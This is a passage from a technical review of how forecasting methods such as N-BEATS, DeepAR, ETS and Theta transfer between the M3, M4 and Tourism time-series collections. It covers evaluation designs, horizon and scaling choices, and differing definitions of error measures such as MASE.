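M3's organisers had tried to recruit neural network researchers, but only one took part, and did poorly. In 2018, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos compared classical and machine learning methods on a subset of M3. Most classical methods were more accurate than the machine learning methods, and even the naive forecast beat many of the machine learning methods. M4 seemed to confirm this the same year, when the six pure machine learning entries ranked 23rd, 37th, 38th, 48th, 54th and 57th of 60.

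Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025), in *ModelRadar*, object that the 2018 study was biased towards datasets with few observations, where neural networks have far too many parameters for the data. The objection is strong, because the study trained its networks on one series at a time and no monthly history in M3 is longer than 126 values. Its results are good evidence against using neural networks as local methods on short series, but they don't show how a network would perform if it learned from all the series together.

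M4's results fit this reading. Pure machine learning methods did badly, but the top two entries, Smyl's hybrid and the learned combination, both used what they learned from many series to forecast each one.

N-BEATS was a more direct test because it has no exponential smoothing or other statistical component. Oreshkin and colleagues trained it separately on each frequency group of each collection.

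| | Best earlier result listed | N-BEATS |
|---|---|---|
| M3 (sMAPE) | 12.71 | 12.37 |
| Tourism (MAPE) | 19.35 | 18.52 |
| M4 (sMAPE) | 11.37 | 11.14 |

N-BEATS beat the best earlier average on all three collections, and on M3 its error was 5% below Theta's. The 2018 conclusion against neural networks therefore doesn't hold for networks trained on many series, even on M3. But N-BEATS scored 15.93% on M3's yearly series, worse than the 15.23% of an earlier hybrid that Smyl helped to develop, and on M4's monthly microeconomic series it was about a third of a point worse than the competition winner.

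Each N-BEATS score comes from the median forecast of 180 networks, which is a lot of computing for a gain of a few per cent. An ensemble a tenth of that size is less than 0.5% worse in OWA on M4, so most of the gain takes much less computing.

These results show that a network design can transfer between collections. They do not show whether a trained network can, because Oreshkin and colleagues retrained the same architecture for each collection. They also adjusted the training. The number of training steps ranged from 20 for some of M3's yearly networks to 15,000 for the largest groups in M4. For Tourism, they trained only on MAPE, because this worked best on the last part of the histories, which they had set aside for tuning. Someone who applied N-BEATS to a fourth collection would have to make similar adjustments.

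### When each kind of method does well

An average over a whole collection can hide the conditions under which a method is good. Cerqueira and colleagues compared 24 methods on the monthly and quarterly series of M1 (the data from the first M competition), M3, M4 and Tourism. They fitted eight classical methods to each series separately and trained the other 16 (four machine learning regressions and 12 neural networks) on each frequency group of each collection. They used every method to forecast 12 months or four quarters ahead and scored the forecasts with sMAPE.

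NHITS, a neural network related to N-BEATS, had the lowest average error, and ETS came second. The lead depended heavily on the conditions.

| Condition | Most accurate methods |
|---|---|
| First step ahead | ETS and Theta |
| Last step ahead | NHITS |
| Series that vary around a stable level | Theta |
| Series without a stable level | NHITS |
| Hardest 10% of series | Simple exponential smoothing, then ETS and Theta |
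| Each method's own worst 10% of series | NHITS, then gradient-boosted trees (LightGBM) |

Monthly forecasts in the competitions cover at least 18 steps, so the average scores mostly reflect the later steps, where neural networks are strongest. A business that only needs next month's figure may do just as well with ETS.

ETS also wins more often than its average error suggests. If errors within 10% of each other count as a tie, NHITS and ETS tie on a large share of the series. ETS has a higher average error mainly because its bad forecasts are further off than those of NHITS.

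The finding about hard series needs more caution because Cerqueira and colleagues call a series hard if the seasonal naive forecast does badly on it. This definition selects series whose seasonal pattern is weak or has broken down, which favors simple exponential smoothing because it ignores seasons. On series with a clear seasonal pattern, the method had the highest error of the ten in the detailed comparison.

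ETS and Theta were also more accurate than NHITS on anomalous observations, meaning values outside the 99% prediction interval of the seasonal naive forecast. Forecasters can't identify such values in advance, so the result matters mainly to those who expect disruptions and care a lot about errors during them.

ARIMA had the highest average error of the ten, but the researchers had limited its search for a good model to 20 attempts per series to save time. The result is therefore weak evidence of how ARIMA would perform with a full search.

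Cerqueira and colleagues pool the four collections for this analysis. M4 supplies 95% of the series, M3 about 3% and Tourism only 1%, so the results mostly reflect M4. If Theta did well at short horizons on M4 but badly on Tourism, the Tourism results would barely change the pooled figures. Separate results for each collection would have been much more useful for judging transfer.

### Why the data became standard

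The split between historical and test data is fixed, so researchers can compare a new method's scores directly with the original entrants', as long as the horizon and error measure match.

The International Institute of Forecasters also offers downloads of the M3 series together with the original forecasts of all 24 methods, and the R package Mcomp contains both. Researchers can therefore apply new measures to old entries. For example, they can calculate MASE, which was introduced in 2006, for forecasts submitted to M3 years earlier.

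M4 went further, with most participants sharing their code and the organisers reproducing the majority of the submissions. The organisers also published their scoring code, which should have reduced disputes about how to calculate the measures.

The data are also free and easy to load. The forecasting archive at Monash University redistributes all three collections, along with many others, in a common format, so a researcher can test a method on several collections with one program.

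Publishing standards also pushed researchers to use the M3 data. Hyndman, who edited the *International Journal of Forecasting* for many years, wrote that it was hard to publish a new method there unless it was competitive with the M3 entrants. Makridakis and colleagues reported that the M3 article had 1,334 citations by May 2019, making it the fifth most cited in that journal.

Heavy use is a problem because the test values have been public for years. In their M4 editorial, Makridakis and colleagues warn that methods now tend to overfit M3, and that some researchers choose settings to get the accuracy they want on test values they already know. If hundreds of papers try variations of methods on the same 3,003 series, some will do well by luck even if nobody intends to cheat, and those are the ones that are published. In *M4 Forecasting Competition*, Hyndman welcomed M4's series as a replacement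 for M3 data that had been "done to death".

A record set on M3 after 2000 is weaker evidence of a method's accuracy than Theta's original win, because Theta's developers could not see the test values. The same applies to records set on Tourism after its contest ended and on M4 after 2018. Testing a method on a second collection gives some protection against settings tuned to the first collection's test values, but only if the researcher did not also tune them to the second's.

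## How cross-dataset tests are set up

Researchers test transfer between M3, M4 and Tourism in four main ways, which differ in what the model trains on and what it forecasts.

| Design | Example of training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Within one collection | Part of M4 | The rest of M4 |
| One source, one target | M4 | Tourism |
| One dataset out | M3 and M4, then M4 and Tourism, then M3 and Tourism | The collection left out each time |
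| Outside data | Retail sales or simulated series | All three collections |

### Within one collection

Researchers usually split a collection by time. The model trains on the earlier values of every series, then forecasts the last values of the same series. A good score shows that the method suits the collection, but not that the trained model could forecast a series it was not trained on.

Researchers can also divide a collection by series. They train a model on the histories of some series and forecast the future values of others, whose histories the model receives only as input. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, compared this split with a split by time for choosing a model, using 11 datasets and 10 neural network architectures. They kept 30% of the series in each dataset for the final test only. Models chosen with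 the split by series gave more accurate final forecasts, but the split by time gave slightly better estimates of the error to expect. The final test also included later values of the other 70% of series, so the gain in accuracy was not measured on new series alone.

Neither split tests a model on a new collection. *Fidel-TS* (2025) compared tests within a dataset with tests across datasets, using other data. For one dataset, it used six subjects for training and three for testing. Tests across datasets produced higher errors overall and a different ranking of the models. A forecaster who picks a model for Tourism by its M4 score may therefore pick the wrong one.

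### One source and one target

The simplest cross-dataset test is to train a model on M4 and use it to forecast Tourism. To tell whether the transferred model is worth using, researchers need to compare its error with that of a local method, such as Theta, on Tourism. They also need the error of the same architecture trained on Tourism to calculate the generalization gap, which is the increase in error caused by training on a different dataset.

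N-BEATS has an average MAPE of 18.82% on Tourism after training on M4 and 18.52% after training on Tourism. The 0.30-point gap reflects differences in tuning as well as in training data, because Oreshkin and colleagues tuned the training for Tourism in the second case but used the same settings for all the transferred models.

A test with one source also can't show how much the result depends on that source. Oreshkin and colleagues trained N-BEATS on M4 and, separately, on economic data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The Federal Reserve data has 290,000 series, nearly three times as many as M4, but the model trained on it had a higher error on Tourism's monthly series, 21.23% compared with 19.33% for the model trained on M4. ForecastPro's error was 19.91%, so N-BEATS was more accurate than ForecastPro when trained on M4 but less accurate when trained on the Federal Reserve data.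 *Towards Foundation Time Series Model* (2024), which transfers models between M3 and M4, also reports that the choice of source strongly affects accuracy.

Using one source dataset for several targets shows how results vary with the target. *MetaARIMA* (Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares, 2026) does this with M4 as the source and M1, M3 and Tourism as the targets. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) uses two source-target pairs, M3 to M1 and M1 to Tourism. Both the source and the target differ between the pairs, so a difference in results could come from either.

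*Multi-scale hypergraph meets LLMs* (2026) and *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for LLM-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) both train on M4 and test on M3, then do the reverse. SCALER, the system in the second paper, has an average sMAPE of 12.76% from M4 to M3 and 12.36% from M3 to M4.

M4 is an easier target than M3, so a lower error on M4 doesn't show that M3 is the better source. When N-BEATS trains on the target itself, its error is 12.37% on M3 and 11.14% on M4. SCALER's error is about 3% higher than N-BEATS's on M3 and 11% higher on M4. This suggests that M4 is the better source, as one would expect from its size and variety, though the comparison is rough because the architectures differ.

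### Leaving one collection out

In a full one-dataset-out evaluation, each collection is the target once and the others form the source, so a method cannot get a good result just because the researcher picked a favourable target.

Few studies hold out each of these datasets in turn. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2023) do so in *Feature-aligned N-BEATS with Sinkhorn divergence*, training a modified N-BEATS on two of M3, M4 and Tourism and testing it on the third. Their method needs at least two training datasets because it penalizes the network for representing series from different datasets differently. The penalty is meant to make the network rely on features that the datasets share.

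Lee and colleagues base this on an existing theorem about learning from several sources. In simplified notation, it is

$$R_T \le \sum_k \pi_k R_k + d(S^*, T) + \max_{i \ne j} d'(S_i, S_j) + \lambda$$

Here $R_T$ is the expected error on the target and $R_k$ the expected error on source $k$. $S^*$ is the mixture of sources, with weights $\pi_k$, that most resembles the target. The distances $d$ and $d'$ measure how different two sets of inputs are. The last term, $\lambda$, is large if the same input leads to different outcomes in the sources and in the target.

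Training can reduce the errors on the sources, and the penalty is meant to reduce the distance between the sources. Without data from the target, training cannot reduce $\lambda$ or the distance from the sources to the target. Adding a source helps if it makes the mixture more like the target, but it can hurt by increasing the third term, which depends on the two sources that differ most. The theorem covers functions with outputs between 0 and 1, so it is only a guide to what matters in forecasting.

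The rotation has a practical problem with these collections, which is that M4 dominates any pool it belongs to.

| Collection left out | Series in the pool | M4's share of series | M4's share of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 | 101,311 | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| Tourism | 103,003 | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| M4 | 4,314 | 0% | 0% |

M4 has 100,000 series, while M3 and Tourism together have 4,314. Leaving out M3 or Tourism is therefore almost the same as training on M4 alone, unless the researcher rebalances the pool. When M4 is left out, the model trains only on the two smaller datasets. If it then forecasts M4 badly, the reason could be a lack of training data or a poor match between the collections.

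One remedy is to draw training batches equally often from every dataset, as *The Few Govern the Many* (2025) does with 41 datasets. But if M3, Tourism and M4 contributed equally, each M3 series would appear about 33 times as often as each M4 series, and each Tourism series about 76 times as often. A large network might then memorise the smaller datasets. Researchers could instead cut M4 down to a random sample of about 3,000 series and repeat the test with several samples. This would leave most of M4 unused, but it would help to separate the effect of a dataset's size from the effect of its contents.

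### Training on outside data

The fourth design uses training data from outside M3, M4 and Tourism and tests on all three. The same trained model can forecast every collection, so a difference between its results on M3 and Tourism cannot come from a difference in training data.

Olivares and colleagues pretrain on 1.58 billion retail series, sampled at intervals from daily to yearly, and on artificial series that combine trends, seasonal waves and noise. They then test on 15 frequency groups from M1, M3, M4 and Tourism. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) relies only on simulated data.

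Private retail data are unlikely to contain the test series, but outsiders cannot check this or repeat the training. Simulated data avoid both problems, although a researcher who knows the benchmarks well may simulate the kinds of patterns they contain.

Two models trained on different outside data are also hard to compare, because either the architecture or the data could explain the better score. Olivares and colleagues deal with this by training several architectures on the same data.

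Some tests combine features of these designs. *MOMENT* (2024), which introduces a family of pretrained forecasting models, reports results on the 40% of M3 and M4 that was held out from pretraining. If pretraining included the other 60%, the test splits each collection by series, so a good score is weaker evidence that the models transfer to a new collection.

*MOMENT* also leaves out the daily, weekly and hourly series, partly because none of the deep learning models gave promising zero-shot forecasts for them. The decision is understandable because there were few such series, but it makes the models' average results look better.

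Papers use different names for these designs. *Energy-Aware Pattern Disentanglement* (2025) uses "zero-shot transfer" for training on one source dataset and forecasting another, and "zero-shot forecasting" for applying a pretrained foundation model. Many papers call both zero-shot forecasting.

### The zero-shot rules, step by step

A researcher might, for example, train a network on M4 and test it on Tourism under the zero-shot rules of Oreshkin and colleagues.

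The researcher first has to make sure that M4 and Tourism share no series, including rescaled or shifted copies. If M4 contained a hotel series in thousands of nights and Tourism had the same series in single nights, a network that rescales its inputs would treat them as identical. It could then have trained on the values it was supposed to forecast. Oreshkin and colleagues checked only for exact matches, which would miss such copies.

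Next, the researcher keeps the original division of each series into history and test values, so that the scores can be compared with those of the competition entrants. The choice of split can matter a great deal. For example, earlier papers had divided the freeway traffic data in three ways, and Oreshkin and colleagues ran the same methods on each. They measured error as the total absolute error divided by the total of the actual values.

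| Method | Split 1 | Split 2 | Last 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 0.178 | 0.841 | 0.170 |
| ARIMA | 0.145 | 0.500 | 0.153 |
| N-BEATS trained on traffic data | 0.114 | 0.230 | 0.111 |

Theta's error is almost five times as large on the second split as on the first, so comparing a new method's score on one split with Theta's score on another does not reliably show which method is more accurate.

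The original splits allow only one forecast per series. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) contrasts this with time series cross-validation, in which a model forecasts the same series from several successive dates. A single split across many series tests whether a model can handle varied data, but it is much less informative about whether the model stays accurate as conditions change.

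The network must then forecast the Tourism series one at a time. The researcher may not, for example, give it an average seasonal pattern calculated from all the monthly series or choose the input length that works best for Tourism as a whole.

Finally, any adjustment for a series may use only that series' own history. For example, a researcher could hold back the last two years of a hotel series' history, check which of several input lengths forecasts them best, and use that length for that series only. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* tests two versions of its method, and only the zero-shot version could satisfy this rule, because the other is fine-tuned on earlier parts of the target data.

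These rules restrict the model's access to the target dataset but not the researcher's. A researcher can still try ten source datasets, compare the forecasts with the public test values and publish only the best result.

### Matching frequencies and horizons

Oreshkin and colleagues normally forecast each group with a network trained on the same frequency, so the M4 monthly network forecasts Tourism's monthly series. This doesn't work for M3's "other" group, because M4's "other" series mix weekly, daily and hourly data, with horizons of 13, 14 and 48 steps. They used the M4 quarterly network instead, because its eight-step horizon matches the M3 group's.

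The frequency mismatch had little effect on N-BEATS, whose sMAPE on the group was 4.34%, compared with 4.24% after training on the group itself. DeepAR's error rose from 7.11% to 13.09%, though the model also transferred badly to M3's monthly series, where the frequencies matched.

Transfer from M3 to M4 is more awkward because M3 has no groups labelled weekly, daily or hourly. *Multi-scale hypergraph meets LLMs* and *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for LLM-based Time Series Forecasting* both use the M3 monthly model for all three. M3's monthly data differ from M4's hourly data in season length (12 steps versus usually 24) and forecast horizon (18 steps versus 48). The weekly, daily and hourly groups together contain only 5% of M4's series, so even very poor forecasts for them might barely affect the average.

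Horizons can differ even when the frequencies match. M4's monthly horizon is 18 steps, but Tourism's is 24. There are several ways to deal with this:

- Train the M4 network to forecast 24 steps. The original horizon limits only the test, so the researcher can cut longer windows from the histories. If the input is twice as long as the output, each window takes 72 values, but the shortest monthly history in M4 has only 42. The shortest series then need padding or drop out.
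- Forecast 18 steps, add those forecasts to the history and forecast again. Errors in the first forecast then affect the second.
- Shorten the Tourism test to 18 months. This is easy, but the result is no longer comparable with the original competition.

If the source horizon is longer than the target's, the researcher can discard the extra steps. For example, a network trained on M4's yearly series forecasts six years, and Tourism's yearly series need only four. *Neural Forecasting at Scale* (Chatigny, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses Tourism to show that the source horizon should be at least as long as the target's.

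Many studies set their own horizons, so "Tourism" can mean several different tests.

| Study | Monthly | Quarterly | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original competition, Oreshkin and colleagues, Olivares and colleagues | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| Wolff and colleagues | 18 | 8 | 6 |
| Cerqueira and colleagues, *MetaARIMA* | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Cerqueira and colleagues, *ModelRadar* | 12 | 4 | not tested |

Changing the forecast horizon also changes how much history is left before the test period. A six-year test leaves the shortest yearly Tourism series with only five values, instead of the original seven. *Towards Foundation Time Series Model* uses a horizon of six steps for transfer between M3 and M4, which makes the frequency groups easy to combine but reduces the monthly test to a third of its original length.

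### Scaling the input

In the worked example, the two years of history in the hotel series were 80, 120, 160, 90, 90, 125, 170 and 95 thousand nights. A network that divides its input by the largest value, 170, receives 0.47, 0.71, 0.94, 0.53, 0.53, 0.74, 1.00 and 0.56.

Suppose the network then outputs 0.56, 0.76, 1.05 and 0.59. Multiplying by 170 gives forecasts of about 95, 129, 179 and 100 thousand nights. If the data were in single nights, the network's inputs and outputs would be the same, and only the multiplier would change.

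Olivares and colleagues point out that, without scaling, series with large values influence the parameters more during training, which makes it harder for a model to learn patterns that work at every scale.

Oreshkin and colleagues found that scaling by the largest value made no significant difference to N-BEATS when it trained and tested on the same dataset. A researcher who tested only within one dataset would therefore have had no reason to include this scaling, even though it protects the model from very large errors on a new dataset. Oreshkin and colleagues also replaced DeepAR's default scaling with a similar method, which made its results better and more stable.

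This method leaves some differences between collections. A series that moves between 1,000 and 1,010 becomes an almost flat line between 0.99 and 1.00, while a series that moves between 1 and 11 fills most of the range. One extreme value can also push the other values in a window towards zero.

### How the average can change the winner's lead

How a researcher averages the errors can affect the conclusion, even when two methods are tested on the same values. The table compares the MAPE of N-BEATS, trained on M4, with that of LeeCBaker, the entry from the Tourism contest on Kaggle.

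| | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS trained on M4 | 23.57 | 14.66 | 19.33 |
| LeeCBaker | 22.73 | 15.14 | 20.19 |
| Series | 518 | 427 | 366 |
| Horizon | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Forecast points (series × horizon) | 2,072 | 3,416 | 8,784 |

N-BEATS is better on quarterly and monthly data, but worse on yearly data. Published Tourism averages usually give each forecast point the same weight. For N-BEATS this is

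$$\frac{2{,}072 \times 23.57 + 3{,}416 \times 14.66 + 8{,}784 \times 19.33}{14{,}272} \approx 18.8$$

The same calculation gives 19.35 for LeeCBaker, so N-BEATS leads by about half a point. If each series has the same weight instead, the average for N-BEATS is

$$\frac{518 \times 23.57 + 427 \times 14.66 + 366 \times 19.33}{1{,}311} \approx 19.5$$

and LeeCBaker's is 19.55. The lead shrinks from 0.52 points to 0.06, because the yearly group's weight rises from 15% to 40%. A third option is to average the three group scores equally, which gives N-BEATS a lead of 0.17 points.

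These averages suit different uses. An organisation that needs one forecast for each of many series should probably weight by series, while one that uses every month of a two-year forecast might prefer to weight by point. But it would be misleading to cite the half-point lead as evidence that the transferred network is clearly better on Tourism. The group scores are more informative, and they show that transfer worked less well for yearly data.

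The same issue arises when researchers average across collections. Olivares and colleagues object to giving every dataset equal weight, because small datasets then have too much influence, so they use weighted averages as well as separate results. But if the weights depend on the number of series, M4 again dominates the average.

### Different errors with the same name

Olivares and colleagues report a "MASE" of 0.368 for automatic ARIMA on monthly Tourism data. In *MetaARIMA*, Cerqueira and colleagues report 1.217, more than three times as high, for nominally the same method on the same series.

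The horizons differ, at 24 months for the first figure and 12 for the second. Forecasts further ahead usually have larger errors, so this should have made the first figure higher, not lower. The main reason must be the formula. Olivares and colleagues define MASE as

$$\frac{\sum_{s,i}|y_{s,T+i}-\hat{y}_{s,T+i}|}{\sum_{s,i}|y_{s,T+i}-\tilde{y}_{s,T+i}|}$$

where $\tilde{y}$ is a naive forecast and the sums cover every series $s$ and every step $i$. The usual MASE divides each series' error by the naive method's errors within the history, and only then averages over the series. This version uses the naive method's errors in the test period. It also adds up all the errors before dividing, so series with large values count for more.

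Oreshkin and colleagues give another formula, in which the denominator covers both the history and the test period. The hotel forecast from the worked example had an average error of 4 thousand nights, but its score depends on which version of the formula is used.

| Naive errors in the denominator | Average naive error | "MASE" |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive, history only | 7.5 | 0.53 |
| Seasonal naive, history and test period | 7.25 | 0.55 |
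| Seasonal naive, test period only | 7 | 0.57 |
| Plain naive, test period only | 32 | 0.13 |

For this series, the choice between the seasonal and the plain naive forecast matters far more than the choice of period, and it may also explain much of the difference for ARIMA. Olivares and colleagues describe their naive forecast as seasonal. If it is, 0.368 means that ARIMA's total error was 63% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's. But in *MetaARIMA*, ARIMA's MASE is only 9% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's 1.344, and in the original competition its monthly MAPE was only 6% lower.

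The extra weight on large series could explain some of this. It seems more likely, though, that the denominator was the plain naive forecast, which ignores seasons and does very badly on monthly tourism data.

Cerqueira and colleagues use another variant in their study of splitting by series. They divide all errors by one number, the seasonal naive method's average error over all the series available for training. This keeps the scale the same when the test series change, which suits their study, but the scores cannot be compared with ordinary MASE.

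M3 also has its own version of sMAPE. It omits the absolute values in the denominator, so each step contributes $200\,|y-\hat{y}|/(y+\hat{y})$ to the average.

This gives the same result as the usual formula if the actual value and the forecast are both positive. All the actual values in M3 are positive, so the difference matters only when a method forecasts a negative number, for example by extending a steep decline too far. If the actual value is 10 and the forecast is −5, the usual sMAPE is 200 and M3's is 600. If the forecast is −12, M3's version gives −2,200, which would lower the method's average error. Such cases should be rare, so this is a much smaller problem than the different versions of MASE.

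Software can also change a score. In *MetaARIMA*, Cerqueira and colleagues note that their results for standard methods differ slightly from earlier published ones because they used another implementation. The safest comparison is therefore between methods that one study ran on the same test values with the same code. If a new paper copies its baseline scores from an older one, a small improvement may come from differences in the horizon, the formula or the averaging.

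### The dispute over longer horizons

Olivares and colleagues associate GIFT-Eval with horizons 10 or 15 times the original ones, and object that these go far beyond what people plan for. The objection probably cannot apply to all the data, because horizons this long are impossible for most of M4's yearly series and many of its monthly ones. Ten times the yearly horizon is 60 years, but the average yearly series has only 37 values. Fifteen times the monthly horizon is 270 months, but the average monthly series has 234 values. Such horizons are feasible mainly for M4's weekly, daily and hourly groups, which contain 5% of its series.

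There is a reasonable case for a longer test for those groups, but a much weaker one for monthly business data. M4's hourly horizon of 48 steps covers only two days, and someone who schedules staff or power supplies may need forecasts for several weeks. A longer test also shows whether a model can maintain a daily or weekly pattern over many cycles.

The choice of horizon can also favour one kind of method. In the *ModelRadar* comparison, the local methods ETS and Theta were most accurate at the first forecast step, while NHITS, a neural network, was most accurate at the last. If that pattern holds at longer horizons, using them will tend to make neural networks look better against local methods, even if the networks transfer no better between datasets.

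## Neural networks trained on one collection and tested on another

In 2020, Oreshkin and colleagues trained networks on M4 and used them, without retraining, to forecast M3 and Tourism. They described this as the first time a neural network had succeeded at zero-shot point forecasting across a wide variety of series. Many later experiments use M3, M4 or Tourism in the same way, although the field has since shifted to much larger models pretrained on many datasets.

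N-BEATS lost little accuracy when it was tested on a different collection from the one it was trained on, and it was still more accurate than Theta on average. DeepAR lost so much that it became less accurate than the seasonal naive forecast on Tourism. Training on a large and varied collection is therefore not enough to ensure that a network forecasts well on another.

### How N-BEATS builds a forecast

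N-BEATS passes a window of past values through a chain of blocks. Each block is a small network of four layers with two outputs. One is a partial forecast of the future values. The other is a backcast, the block's reconstruction of its own input. N-BEATS subtracts the backcast from the input, passes the remainder to the next block, and adds up all the partial forecasts at the end:

$$x_{\ell} = x_{\ell-1} - \hat{x}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \hat{y}_{\ell}$$

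Here $x_\ell$ is the input of block $\ell$, $\hat{x}_\ell$ its backcast, $\hat{y}_\ell$ its partial forecast and $L$ the number of blocks.

The hotel series from the worked example shows how this could go with three blocks. The figures are hypothetical and in thousands of nights.

| Block | Input | Partial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80, 120, 160, 90, 90, 125, 170, 95 | 116.25 in every quarter |
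| 2 | −36.25, 3.75, 43.75, −26.25, −26.25, 8.75, 53.75, −21.25 | −31.25, 6.25, 48.75, −23.75 |
| 3 | −5, −2.5, −5, −2.5, 5, 2.5, 5, 2.5 | 11.25 in every quarter |

The first block finds the average level and removes it. The second finds the seasonal pattern in what remains, leaving only the growth from the first year to the second. The third extends that growth. The three blocks' forecasts add up to about 96, 134, 176 and 104, close to the actual sales of 96, 132, 180 and 100.

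The general version of N-BEATS does not assign the level to one block and the seasons to another, so a trained network might not separate them so neatly. In the version that Oreshkin and colleagues mainly studied, all 30 blocks have the same weights and produce different outputs only because they receive different inputs.

### The argument that N-BEATS adapts to each series

The weights stay fixed when a network moves from M4 to Tourism, so it might seem unable to adjust to the new data. Oreshkin and colleagues argue that N-BEATS does adjust, through its backcasts. Let $\mu_\ell$ be the total that the first $\ell$ blocks subtract from the window $x$. Then

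$$\mu_\ell = \mu_{\ell-1} + q\big(f(x-\mu_{\ell-1})\big), \qquad \mu_0 = 0$$

where $f$ stands for the layers of a block and $q$ for the step that turns their output into a backcast. The functions $f$ and $q$ are the same for every series, but $\mu_\ell$ is not. Oreshkin and colleagues treat these totals as extra parameters that N-BEATS calculates for each series while forecasting it. They see this as a form of meta-learning, which means training on many tasks so that a model can handle a new one with little data.

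They then show that, if the backcasts are small, subtracting them has about the same effect as leaving the window alone and changing the weights of the block's last layer. Let $G$ be the matrix that turns a block's internal features into a partial forecast, $Q$ the matrix that turns them into a backcast, and $J_f$ the matrix of derivatives of $f$. The forecast is approximately

$$\hat{y} \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} G_\ell\, f(x), \qquad G_1 = G, \qquad G_\ell = G_{\ell-1}\big[I - J_f(x_{\ell-1})\,Q\big]$$

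The derivatives depend on the series, so each series gets its own matrices $G_\ell$. The comparison is plausible because several established meta-learning methods also adapt mainly the last layer.

The mechanism needs at least two blocks, and $f$ must be non-linear. If $f$ were linear, its derivatives would be the same everywhere, and the chain would reduce to one fixed matrix that gives every series the same weights on its past values.

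The argument has two weaknesses. The approximation assumes small backcasts, but the first backcast in the hotel example removes most of the window, and a trained N-BEATS may well do the same. The exact version doesn't need that assumption, but it is less specific to N-BEATS, because the values that reach the later layers of any deep network depend on the input. The mathematics shows how N-BEATS could adapt to a new series, but experiments are needed to find out whether this is why it transfers.

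### How much accuracy the networks lost

The last column of the table gives the generalization gap as a percentage. The scores are MAPE for Tourism and sMAPE for the rest.

| Network | Source | Target | Trained on target | Trained on source | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | M4 | M3 | 12.37 | 12.44 | 0.6% |
| N-BEATS | M4 | Tourism | 18.52 | 18.82 | 1.6% |
| N-BEATS | FRED | M3 | 12.37 | 12.69 | 2.6% |
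| N-BEATS | FRED | M4 | 11.14 | 11.70 | 5.0% |
| N-BEATS | FRED | Tourism | 18.52 | 19.94 | 7.7% |
| DeepAR | M4 | M3 | 12.67 | 14.76 | 16.5% |
| DeepAR | M4 | Tourism | 19.27 | 24.79 | 28.6% |

FRED is the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

After training only on M4, N-BEATS had a lower error than Theta on M3 (Theta's was 13.01%) and ForecastPro on Tourism (ForecastPro's was 19.84%). After training on FRED, its error on M4 was 11.70%, about the same as the 11.72% of the team that came second in the M4 competition. That team had developed its method for M4, though it also had to forecast without seeing the test values.

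When trained on the target dataset, DeepAR was only 0.3 points worse than N-BEATS on M3 and 0.75 points worse on Tourism. A researcher who compared the two only in this way would have had little reason to expect them to transfer so differently.

### Where the losses occurred

The averages hide large differences between frequency groups.

| Target | N-BEATS trained on target | N-BEATS trained on M4 | DeepAR trained on target | DeepAR trained on M4 |
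|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 yearly | 15.93 | 15.25 | 13.33 | 14.76 |
| M3 quarterly | 8.84 | 9.07 | 9.07 | 9.28 |
| M3 monthly | 13.11 | 13.25 | 13.72 | 16.15 |
| M3 other | 4.24 | 4.34 | 7.11 | 13.09 |
| Tourism yearly | 21.44 | 23.57 | 21.14 | 21.51 |
| Tourism quarterly | 14.78 | 14.66 | 15.82 | 22.01 |
| Tourism monthly | 19.29 | 19.33 | 20.18 | 26.64 |

Almost all of the accuracy N-BEATS lost on Tourism was on the yearly series, where its error rose by 10%. This left it level with the naive forecast (23.61%) and slightly behind Theta (23.45%). The published average gives yearly series little weight, and the N-BEATS gap on Tourism grows from 1.6% to 4.4% if every series counts equally.

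The training objective may affect how well the networks transfer. The Tourism networks were trained on MAPE alone, while the M4 networks were trained on a mixture of MAPE, sMAPE and MASE. Because MAPE penalises large overestimates, training on it alone biases a network toward lower forecasts. On M3's yearly series, N-BEATS was more accurate after training on M4 than after training on M3, probably because M4 has 23,000 yearly series and M3 has only 645.

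DeepAR shows the opposite pattern on Tourism. Its yearly error barely changed, and at 21.51% it was lower than that of any original entry that Oreshkin and colleagues list. But its error rose by 39% on quarterly series and 32% on monthly ones, making it much less accurate than the seasonal naive forecast on both.

### Is seasonality the reason?

Yearly data have no seasonal pattern, while quarterly and monthly Tourism data have a strong one, so seasonality may explain why models transfer better to some groups than to others. The best evidence comes from the quarterly data, where one DeepAR model trained on M4 forecast both M3 and Tourism eight steps ahead. Its error exceeded that of a model trained on the target dataset by only 2% on M3 but by 39% on Tourism. Tourism's much stronger seasonality can explain this gap, but forecast length can't because it was the same for both.

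DeepAR may have had trouble with seasonal data even before the transfer. On M4, it had a lower error than N-BEATS on yearly series (12.36% against 12.91%) but a clearly higher one on quarterly (10.82% against 9.21%) and monthly series (13.71% against 12.02%). On both quarterly and monthly series, it also did worse than the best single statistical method in the competition. Its poor results on Tourism could therefore come from a weak source model as well as from a failure to transfer.

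Several other differences between the networks could also matter:

- **Ensembles.** Each N-BEATS forecast is the median of many networks, 30 or 90 according to different parts of the paper, with inputs from two to seven horizons long. Each DeepAR forecast is the median of 30 runs with the same settings. The N-BEATS ensemble is more varied, which may protect it against an input length that suits M4 but not Tourism.
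- **Tuning.** Oreshkin and colleagues tuned DeepAR because its default settings often gave poor results. Their quarterly DeepAR network has only two layers of 20 cells, whereas each N-BEATS block has four layers of 512 units.
- **Repeated forecasts.** DeepAR forecasts one step at a time and uses each forecast as input for the next, so early errors can grow. N-BEATS forecasts the whole horizon at once. This could contribute to DeepAR's losses on monthly series, which have the longest horizons.

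Differences in scaling are a less likely cause, because Oreshkin and colleagues scaled the inputs of both networks by their largest values.

The results for hourly electricity and traffic data also weaken a simple seasonal explanation. These series have strong daily patterns, but in three of six tests DeepAR was more accurate after training on M4 than after training on the target dataset. On the last seven days of the electricity data, DeepAR's error was 0.532 after training on M4 and 0.765 after training on electricity. Theta's error was 0.191. Both DeepAR errors are so large that unstable training is the most likely cause.

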